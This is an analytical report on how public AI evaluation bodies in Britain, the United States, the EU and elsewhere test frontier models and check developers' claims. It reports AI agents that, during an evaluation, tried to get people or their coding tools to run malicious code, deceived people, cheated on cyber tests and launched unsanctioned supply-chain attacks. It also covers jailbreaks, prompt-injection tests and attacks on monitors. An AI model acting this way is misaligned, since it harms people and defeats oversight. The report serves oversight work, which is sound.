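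The agent also sent people messages and files intended to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. It counted 19 actions that went beyond the test in 10 of the 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with actions beyond the test | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
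| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The table is weak evidence about how often either model behaves like this, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it left behind, so some of the nine runs may be repeats of one event. If the runs had been independent, a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and Sol would arise by chance only about one time in fifty, but that figure does not apply here.

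The institute was partly to blame. In a number of runs, a mistake in its instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the problem without going beyond the task. But the mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs an agent did this even with the correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, since this had seemed unnecessary with models trained to behave well. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, in its own words, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

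The Institute had some warning. In April it reported that an agent in one of its sealed environments had worked out which organisation was running it and inferred the identity of a human operator. On 21 July, four days before the first of the 19 actions, it published its finding that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Perhaps the people who decided on internet access did not know about these findings.

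Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended the runs and isolated the machines. They also stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models. The report doesn't say when the pause ended. Some testing had probably resumed by 3 September, when GPT-6 Astra was released, because the institute had results on the model by then. It had not finished testing Astra with tools, and the pause may have contributed to the shortage of time.

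The institute promised tighter control over what agents can reach on the internet, monitoring that can block an action while a test is running, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It also began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour and planned a review by METR. In an update on 1 October, it described the security changes it had made and those that remained.

The incident report also comes from an interested party, so the institute's description of itself as "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" deserves the same scepticism as a developer's praise of its own tests. Its admission about internet access, like a developer's report of unfavourable results, is easier to believe. The institute told the public within about a week of discovering the problem, much sooner than Australia's government heard about the Medicare breach.

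### Findings that developers had not supplied

The institute soon had a test for the behaviour that had surprised it, and on 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models do. OpenAI's own test with a forbidden shortcut had suggested the opposite, since Astra never attacked the shortcut and Sol often did.

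Both results can be right, because a model can learn to avoid one kind of shortcut and still take another. But someone who read only OpenAI's card would have concluded that Astra keeps to its limits better than its predecessor. The institute could reach a less reassuring conclusion because it asked its own question and ran its own test.

The institute's result may also overstate the danger, because an agent that recognises a simulation may attack freely when nobody can get hurt. The institute had the same problem with the July incident, where it could not be certain when the agent recognised that its actions were real.

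The institute's work on safeguards is harder to judge from outside. Cavanaugh and Camilleri state that it has identified dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the purpose as finding and fixing weaknesses before many people use a model. If this works, the public sees little evidence of it, because the released model no longer has the flaw. The total doesn't show how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many the companies fixed. It also doesn't show how often the institute found an error in a developer's claim, since that would require the company to have wrongly claimed that its safeguards would hold.

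Frontier companies have let the institute test the monitors they use internally, as well as finished models. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking these monitors. An outsider could not do this with a published system card or ordinary customer access. This access supports the case for voluntary cooperation, since companies may be more willing to expose such systems to a body that cannot fine them.

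### Mythos and Fable 5 in the House of Lords

Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a House of Lords exchange on 16 June 2026, shortly after the American export control order took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market. A peer said that the institute had found ways round the models' safeguards before the launch, including weaknesses that could let someone extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic had released the models "regardless", and asked whether the institute should have the power to delay or prevent such a launch.

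The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before release, but neither confirmed nor denied that it had found those weaknesses. She said the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on what to do about the risks, and would keep relying on each sector's regulators. When another peer asked whether Anthropic was fixing a jailbreak that raised cyber security concerns, she replied that the institute gives developers feedback and publishes its findings. The exchange includes no answer from Anthropic, and the institute's blog has no report on its pre-launch tests of the two models.

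The peer's claim is plausible, because the institute had got past the safeguards of every model in its 2025 report. Even if true, the claim would not by itself show that Anthropic acted recklessly, because if any jailbreak were enough to stop a launch, none of those models could have launched. To judge Anthropic's decision, the public would need to know how much effort the attack took, how useful the instructions were, and whether the company fixed the weakness before the launch. A fix would suggest that voluntary testing had worked, while a serious weakness that Anthropic knowingly left open would support the peer's case for legal powers.

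Ministers do not routinely disclose which models the institute tests. In January 2026 an MP pointed out that Google DeepMind had given the institute early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on such matters, for commercial and security reasons (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Five months later a minister named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in the Lords, so the policy evidently has exceptions.

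Keeping a particular weakness secret is easy to justify because publishing it could help an attacker, but a list of the companies that cooperate seems unlikely to do so. Without such a list, the public cannot work out what share of frontier models the institute tests before release, or whether some developers always refuse. Companies that refuse also avoid criticism that might have persuaded them to cooperate.

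### Seventeen days, or longer

*Politico* reported on 24 September 2026 that the White House's request to OpenAI and Anthropic came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Stan reports that a senior American official told *Politico* the US government made the request because it wanted to review new models first, so that it could secure American systems before partners got access. The official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". If so, the policy had allowed the institute to test Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Astra before their release.

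Neither company would comment. Anthropic had written in its announcement of Mythos 5.1 that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners as quickly as possible. According to Kelly, the newest model was the second in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to the institute.

On 11 October, *The Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. According to a Reuters summary in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give the British early access without coming into conflict with the administration.

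The institute may have lost access for longer than the 17 days between the two newspaper reports, which people sometimes take as the length of the interruption. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without the institute's involvement on 1 September, 40 days before the reported reversal, and neither report says when the testers next received a new model. They had received one by 9 November, when the card for Mythos 5.2 included their results.

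Testing before release stopped, at least for Anthropic's new models. The institute could no longer find weaknesses in time for the company to fix them before launch. British ministers also lost advance notice. In June they had used the institute's early tests of Mythos to help companies and regulators prepare, but they could not do the same for a model the institute had never seen.

The institute could continue to work on models already on sale. It published its findings on Astra's supply-chain attacks four days after *Politico*'s report. But ordinary customer access is limited because the developer's filters stay on. British customers did not have even this access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to a set of American organisations.

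Open-weight models also remained available, because nobody can withdraw a file that people have already downloaded. They are a useful substitute for closed models, but they lag behind them. In July the institute had found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A body that could test only open models would therefore see new hacking abilities several months after criminals could have started using them in closed models.

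For some questions, open models are the right thing to study anyway. On 26 October the institute published a test of *data filtering*, which it could run without any frontier developer's agreement. In data filtering, developers of biological models leave dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked on open-weight protein models without removing too much else, but further training could undo the protection.

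On 12 October, the day after the reported reversal, the institute set out its view of good practice in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It wrote that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. It has never had the power to impose requirements, but it depends on developers' goodwill and so has an obvious reason to reassure them. Outsiders cannot tell whether that reason affects its choice of words.

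### The directors' letter of November 2026

The institute was blunter seven weeks later, on 29 November. Its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* about AI that helps to build its successors. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They added that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

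Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter on 30 November, the day he presented his plans for an international agreement on AI. The timing helped him politically, but the published letter still contains the directors' hedges. Some of the stronger language may be Burnham's own. Reuters attributes to the letter the statement that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", but in the transcript that Byrne published, Burnham says this as his own comment after he finishes quoting.

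The quoted passages do not cite evidence, so it is unclear how much of the warning rests on the institute's own work. That work did give the directors plenty of evidence that today's safety techniques have limits, so they could conclude this without taking a developer's word for it. The institute's testers had broken the safeguards of more than 30 models and automated an attack on the strongest ones. They had also watched agents deceive real people and found that Astra has abilities that could let it evade monitoring. The claim that nobody has reliable evidence about future systems is harder to establish, since a company could hold such evidence privately, though it would have strong reasons to publish it.

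The institute is much more dependent on developers for the other part of the warning, that companies' use of AI is speeding up the development of new models. Its own tests show how fast models' abilities grow. In May, it found that the length of hacking tasks models can complete alone was doubling every few months. But faster progress could also come from more computing power or more staff. To separate these causes, an outsider needs companies' internal records, such as how much of the research AI does and how long projects took before companies used AI. METR saw some of those records at Anthropic, but the redactions keep most of that evidence from the public.

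The institute published its *Technical primer*, an introduction to the subject, the day after the directors signed their letter. The primer covers why progress could slow down or speed up, and what evidence would help governments and the public track it. The institute's need to describe this evidence suggests that it did not already have it.

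## Evaluation bodies in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere

The American evaluation body is as old as the British institute but has been much less stable. The Commerce Department created it in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, as the US AI Safety Institute. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, whereas Britain had started with £100 million. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) recounts that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said at the time that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed under the guise of national security.

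When the centre was renamed, the U.S. Department of Commerce gave it the new tasks of looking for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The second task is in tension with testing, because a body that argues against foreign rules has a reason to hope that American models turn out to be safe.

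CAISI took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the autumn of 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) covers the order's effects at NASA. The center's tasks barely changed, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It still seeks voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for hacking, biological and chemical risks.

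Staff changes matter more than renaming. In early 2025 most of the institute's employees were still on probation, which made them easy to dismiss, and Elon Musk's team was looking for costs to cut. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) attributes the institute's survival to pushback from Congress, support in the technology industry and its staff's technical expertise. Musk's company xAI had signed a testing agreement with the institute.

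In April 2026 the administration dropped its plan to appoint a former Anthropic researcher as the centre's director. Chris Fall led the centre instead but resigned in July after about three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre as "tiny" and still without a permanent leader. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no law sets out the centre's responsibilities, so an administration can change them without asking Congress.

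Critics of this record mostly blame the federal government. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites the "gutting of agencies", and the Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls for the government to rebuild its expertise. If they are right, the United States lost expertise because of political decisions, and the loss is not evidence that officials stopped practising evaluation because developers' own tests seemed good enough.

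### What developers agreed to

In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier developer.

On 5 May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The two older agreements continued on renegotiated terms (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, and the new agreements also allow testing in classified settings (Edwards, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, 2026).

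According to a slide presentation by NIST (2026), such an agreement gives testers early access and a waiver of the company's terms of service, so that they can try to break a model's safeguards without violating those terms. The testers share their results with the developer in confidence. The waiver is a small concession for the company, but it is valuable to testers because an ordinary customer who attacked a model for weeks would risk losing their account.

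CAISI also did a good deal of its own testing and research. It built a copy of an office software suite, filled it with thousands of realistic files written by language models, and tested whether AI agents would obey malicious instructions hidden there. It also wrote a program that searches for better attacks by keeping the most successful ones and varying them. Using this program, CAISI found that security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model resists attackers who adapt. An official who knew this would be more cautious about OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra on months-old prompt injections.

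For other tests, CAISI relies on outside partners, including METR and SecureBio, which give it access to private benchmarks or data. Developers use some of the same groups, so a developer and the government may agree about a model partly because they relied on the same people.

### Testing DeepSeek V4 Pro without permission

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 without needing anyone's consent, because DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had released the model's weights and CAISI could run the model on cloud computers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) explains the method in unusual detail.

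CAISI committed to nine benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which the model did badly. DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained its model on two of them: a largely private set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test, in which a model rewrites a program in a different programming language. To check that it had set the model up properly, CAISI also repeated a test that DeepSeek had run, the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, and reproduced DeepSeek's result.

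| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking problems) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

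To combine such scores, CAISI adapted *item response theory*, a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered questions of different difficulty. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$. The chance that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fitted all the results, then put the abilities on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

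By this measure, DeepSeek's model was roughly level with GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. DeepSeek's own figures had suggested that it matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The disagreement came from the choice of tests. CAISI had confirmed one of DeepSeek's scores and did not show that any were false. DeepSeek may have picked benchmarks on which its model did well, or the model's training data may have included some of the public questions. The model may also just be worse at long tasks that involve tools. CAISI's results do not show which of these explanations is correct.

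The eight-month figure also depends on CAISI's choices. CAISI weighted five fields equally, so giving more weight to mathematics, where DeepSeek's model beat Opus 4.6, would shrink the gap. It also limited how much computing the models could use on programming and hacking tasks, and estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a sample of the problems. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that the same model was four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. The two estimates measure different things, but neither supports the impression of a two-month gap.

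CAISI also has an interest in the outcome, since its job includes tracking competition with China. But some of its findings favor DeepSeek. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, had found DeepSeek's earlier models behind on both cost and performance. Anyone with enough computing power can download V4 Pro and rerun the public tests, but outsiders can't rerun PortBench, which CAISI keeps private to stop developers from training on it.

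This is the clearest American example of a public body judging a developer's claim for itself. CAISI asked its own questions, reran one of the developer's tests and defended a different conclusion. The case was politically easy, because the developer was foreign and had not given CAISI any access that it could withdraw.

### Executive Order 14409

A month after CAISI published that evaluation, President Trump gave other agencies the lead in testing how good AI models are at hacking. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, he directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring this ability (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies had to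 consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director, but the order does not mention CAISI.

Under the order's voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Thirty days would be far more time than the three working days the British institute had with Claude Opus 4.6. The order says its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release.

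The Congressional Research Service says this could leave gaps if developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The order provided no new funding and left unclear which organisations would do the technical work. Its benchmarks cover only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but dangerous when used by a biologist could fall below the threshold.

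The arrangement may not have been fully voluntary in practice. Semafor called the reviews "nominally voluntary" and reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government approved. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of early partners. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary. Officials who control access this way can learn more from developers, but they may do so by bargaining, and a company under pressure has reason to tell them what will get its model released.

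### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. CAISI would continue testing internally, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did.

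Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish its research where possible. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's involvement but argued that publishing findings helps outside researchers and companies, and warns businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

The centre has continued to publish some research, judging by NIST's list of publications, although ABC News wrote in November that it had "stopped publishing its research". The list includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that came out a week after the reported instruction, and an item on its successor, GLM-5.3, released in August. The centre also did a joint exercise with the British institute. Under its newest name it has published advice on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with a task, open for comment until 22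 February 2027.

So the pause was either partial or temporary. But the list is much more informative about Chinese models and testing methods than about what the centre has found in unreleased American models, which only a government or a developer's chosen partners can examine.

The administration also declined to release key documents about its voluntary framework for that testing, despite a September agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for them (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Hickok (2026) thinks few people would object to the executive order's cybersecurity measures in isolation, but criticises the order's lack of transparency (*Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*).

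### Can secret testing build skill?

Security agencies can probably add to what developers know about a model's risks. The NSA knows how real attackers work and can test a model against problems that no developer has seen, which is useful because a public benchmark loses value once its questions enter the training data. Testers with security clearance can compare what a model does with secret intelligence about who might use it. CAISI has already chaired a taskforce of specialists from the NSA and the departments of energy, defence and homeland security, so what one agency learned could reach the others.

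Testers make mistakes, and secrecy leaves fewer people to find them. A tester may count refusals as failures or set the computing limit too low. After the British institute published an account of its faulty instructions to AI agents, other laboratories could check for the same error. If a classified team makes such a mistake, its colleagues may repeat it for years. Congress and the public also cannot tell whether a reassuring result came from a thorough test.

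Secret findings can influence decisions faster if the testers work close to the people in charge. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to its science and cyber directors. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The change could give the centre's findings more influence, which most evaluation bodies badly need. But it also takes three experienced people from a tiny organisation, and PBS News later reported concerns about the independence of those who remained.

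### Cryptography at the same agency

NIST has had decades to build its own expertise in cryptography. Some of its standards for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers are based on mathematical structures called lattices. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an internal Claude model's results on lattices, including a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems. On 3 December, NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

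A panel of outside cryptographers had already concluded that the attack did not break the standards, though they expected the attack to improve. NIST's agreement therefore does not prove that its staff worked everything out unaided. But three days is far too short to learn lattice cryptography, so NIST needed people who already knew the subject, whether they analysed the attack themselves or checked the panel's reasoning. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's account of prior knowledge.

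NIST had relied on a better-informed agency before. In 2006 it approved a random number generator that the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed. The next year, outside researchers showed that whoever chose the generator's constants could have kept a secret way to predict its output. NIST did not advise against using it until 2013, after leaked documents revived the suspicion that the NSA had done so. A review committee then urged NIST to strengthen its own expertise so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

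NIST held an open competition to choose encryption that could withstand quantum computers, and anyone could attack the candidates. In 2022 outsiders broke two prominent candidates, one of them with a laptop over a weekend. NIST's staff had studied the candidates for years without finding those weaknesses, so publication helped even skilled officials. The NSA again has the leading role in the classified AI tests, this time without outside critics.

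The comparison is limited because NIST's cryptographers could judge Anthropic's results without asking the company for access. A mathematical proof contains everything an expert needs to check it, and Anthropic supplied its lattice proofs in a form that a computer can verify. NIST's AI testers usually do have to ask for access, because a system card does not contain the model.

### The European AI Office

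The European Union, by contrast, established legal powers first. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk or when a developer's information is insufficient, and it can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A scientific panel of up to 60 outside specialists can also send the Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, which may lead to an investigation. No American or British evaluation body has a comparable right to access a closed model.

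Using these powers well takes technical staff. In 2025 the Commission counted more than 125 people in the AI Office, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators, and the Office has many tasks besides model safety. It has turned to contractors for much of the testing. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, in six lots on subjects including chemical and biological weapons, hacking, and loss of control over AI.

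Buying tests lets the Office start sooner than hiring would, and the Office can specify exactly what it wants. But, as with consultants, the contractors may gain most of the testing experience. A contractor's test would also be hard to defend in court if none of the Office's own staff could explain how it worked.

The Commission's enforcement powers were four months old in early December 2026, too new for a contested case to have gone through the courts. Its record under the EU's law on online platforms suggests that such cases could be slow. It opened its first formal case under that law, against the social network X, in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. If a case over a frontier model took as long, the model might be obsolete by the end.

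Politics could also slow enforcement. Anton Leicht, a critic whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that repeated delays have weakened the AI Act and that acting against frontier developers is politically fragile. He thinks states without such developers would do better to govern how people use AI. If he is right, the Office could gain the knowledge and legal authority to challenge a company and still hesitate.

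### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Most states have neither the American centre's access nor the European Union's powers. To find out what they do have, Schwab and colleagues read laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, as of 30 July 2026. They recorded each relevant provision separately, in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when they had confirmed that a jurisdiction had no provision, so that readers can distinguish a real gap from a provision the researchers had not looked for.

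Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these four areas. Eleven had at least one provision in all four, and five had more than one in each. Even numerous provisions may be of little use to regulators, since three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI.

The prohibitions address what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system is able to do, so regulators must usually wait for harm before they can act. An authority that investigates only after an accident gets little practice at testing models beforehand.

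The study, a working paper, measures rules and institutions, not anyone's skill, so it counts an evaluation body with two employees the same as one with a hundred. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) comes closer to measuring skill. It assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators and found most of them relatively well prepared in their institutions but weaker in technical evaluation and in checking compliance. It also relied on public information, which may miss skill that a government does not disclose. Its contributors included Chinese AI companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax, which have an interest in how governments regulate them.

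Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether states with little power benefit from the safety documents that developers write for the EU. One view is that a company can sell the same model everywhere but give full safety documents only to Europeans, because two sets of paperwork cost little. The other is that the European code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so everyone gets the safer version. Both could be true, in which case a regulator in Nairobi would benefit from a safeguard the EU required but still lack the evidence to judge whether it works.

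### What a small institute gains from shared testing

Institutes can also pool their work. In 2024, American and British testers jointly examined a model before its release, and the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of these institutes. According to NIST, the network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has since published a list of key practices and open questions.

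Singapore's institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, has used the network to test models in languages that developers may neglect. In a joint exercise in 2025, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Malay, Kiswahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to check for problems such as leaking private information and helping with crime. People and an AI system scored the answers.

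The strength of the models' safeguards and the reliability of the automated scoring both varied between languages. A developer's safety score in English would not have revealed either problem. Singapore had good reason to look for both problems because many people there speak Malay or Mandarin. No single institute was likely to have enough fluent speakers of all ten languages.

If each of ten partners prepares the prompts for one language, each gets ten sets of results for roughly the work of producing one, plus some coordination. Singapore still has to trust colleagues elsewhere about a Telugu translation, but they are more dependable than a developer because they have no product to sell. Its staff also get practice in testing, which they would not get from reading another institute's report. Such an exercise would be harder to run on an unreleased closed model, since the developer would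 have to trust every partner with access.

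## Ways to use developers' knowledge while keeping independent judgement

Institutes that pool their tests still need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased closed model. In November 2026 a committee of British MPs called for legal powers that would make permission unnecessary. Other proposals would have public bodies rerun developers' tests, rely on private auditors, or station officials inside companies. All these proposals require public staff with enough practice to use the information they receive.

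### A legal right to test

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counts ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. They include missing rules on access and reporting, no official definition of acceptable risk, too few controls on models that companies use only internally, and no power to stop a release. The committee calls the UK AI Security Institute's work invaluable but warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ". It wants the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks to accept. The institute would remain a technical adviser, separate from whoever holds the legal powers.

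Under such an arrangement, a developer might have to tell a regulator about a new model before release and hand the model over for testing. The institute would test it and advise the regulator, which could then delay the launch. The institute could rerun the developer's tests and look for errors without the developer's consent, and the regulator could act on the institute's conclusions when they differed from the developer's. A right of access would add less to the institute's ability to ask its own questions, because it can already do so.

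The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with people from industry, universities and civil society, argues for keeping testing and regulation apart. It proposes making the AI Safety Institute independent by law but never a regulator, because companies would stop trusting it if it became one. Its model is the National Data Guardian, who gives guidance on health data while the Information Commissioner's Office holds the regulatory powers. The paper and the committee agree on this point but differ more on urgency, since the paper leaves open whether Britain needs a new regulator soon.

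The argument about trust is strongest while access is voluntary. Once a law compels companies to hand over their models, the tester needs their goodwill less. The American drug regulator, for example, both reanalyses companies' data and rules on their products. A better reason for separation is that a body that has approved a model will be reluctant to find later that the model is dangerous, while a separate tester has no earlier approval to defend.

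But a separate regulator has to understand what its adviser tells it. In 2024, according to the Tony Blair Institute, the government had allocated £400 million to the AI institute until the end of the decade and £10 million to build AI skills at existing regulators. If a new regulator got a similarly small share, it would depend on the AI institute much as the AI institute now depends on developers. Another parliamentary committee, on human rights, asked in September for an oversight body "with teeth" to cover the whole AI supply chain, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. A body with such a wide remit would need its own technical staff.

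Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected compulsory testing on 6 December. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) summarises the argument that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, so a British law would do little to restrain it but could deprive Britain of access to the models it needs to defend itself. A day earlier, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, had called for independent researchers to get access to advanced models before commercial release.

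Reynolds's worry is reasonable. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a company can do without British customers for a while. But the warning is partly about laws that would slow development, and a duty to hand over a model for a few weeks of testing need not slow it much. The voluntary system did not protect access either, since access was interrupted in September. Britain could also keep the burden small by accepting the safety report that developers already prepare for the European Union.

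A state without frontier developers may still be able to bargain with access to its data centres. After an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health portal, a parliamentary inquiry recommended that companies be required to give Australia's security agencies early access to models as a condition of training them there (Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). This would work only if companies want Australia's data centres enough to accept the condition and cannot find similar ones elsewhere without it.

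No British or Australian law would help much if the US government told American companies not to comply. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) therefore argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. That is a good reason to seek an international agreement, but a weak reason to delay domestic law until one exists.

### Rerunning a sample of developers' tests

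Even with access, a public body could not repeat every test in a system card. After each major release, it could rerun a random sample of the tests with the developer's settings and publish how its results differ from the developer's.

Suppose a developer has misreported $m$ of its results, by accident or otherwise, and the public body reruns each test with probability $s$. If a rerun always exposes a misreported result, the chance of catching at least one is

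$$1-(1-s)^m$$

The numbers below are hypothetical, because nobody knows how many results developers misreport.

| Share of tests rerun | Chance of catching a single misreported test | Chance of catching at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% |
| 37% | 37% | 90% |

Rerunning a 10 percent sample of tests is therefore more likely to expose a careless developer than to catch a single important error. If a developer misreported five tests in every release, the chance of catching at least one would reach 88 percent after four releases. But if each rerun had only an even chance of exposing a bad result, the chance of catching at least one in a single release would fall from 41 to 23 percent.

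The public body is more likely to catch important errors if it reruns the tests that matter most to the developer's safety argument. Suppose a card reports 100 tests, the argument depends mainly on 20 of them, and three of those 20 are wrong. Rerunning ten of the 20 gives about a 90 percent chance of catching at least one of the three errors, compared with about 27 percent for rerunning ten of all 100. Some of the sample should still be random, or a developer would soon learn which tests nobody repeats.

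A difference between a developer's result and a public body's own result doesn't always mean that one of them made an error. If a developer reports that a model solved 12 of 100 tasks, and the public body finds that it solved 18 of another 100 from the same pool, chance could easily explain the gap. With about 550 tasks in each test, the body would have a four in five chance of detecting a real difference between 12% and 18%. Staff who don't know this would give developers good reason to complain by accusing them of mistakes they hadn't made.

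Replicating developers' tests mainly improves a body's ability to rerun tests and find errors. It also gives staff regular practice, which reviewing documents alone does not. Replication is less useful when a developer reports accurate results from tests that favour its model. The American testers reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores exactly but still disagreed with the company about how good its model was, because their own tests measured other things. If a body spent its whole budget on reruns, developers would decide what it tested.

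The tests regulators care about most are the hardest to rerun. Some biology tests use unpublished laboratory measurements, and human uplift studies need dozens of volunteers and weeks of work. The body could instead rescore the developer's records, which would require the answers, the marking rules and a biologist, but no new volunteers. Rescoring could reveal refusals counted as failures, or participants the developer dropped without good reason, but it would not reveal a badly designed study.

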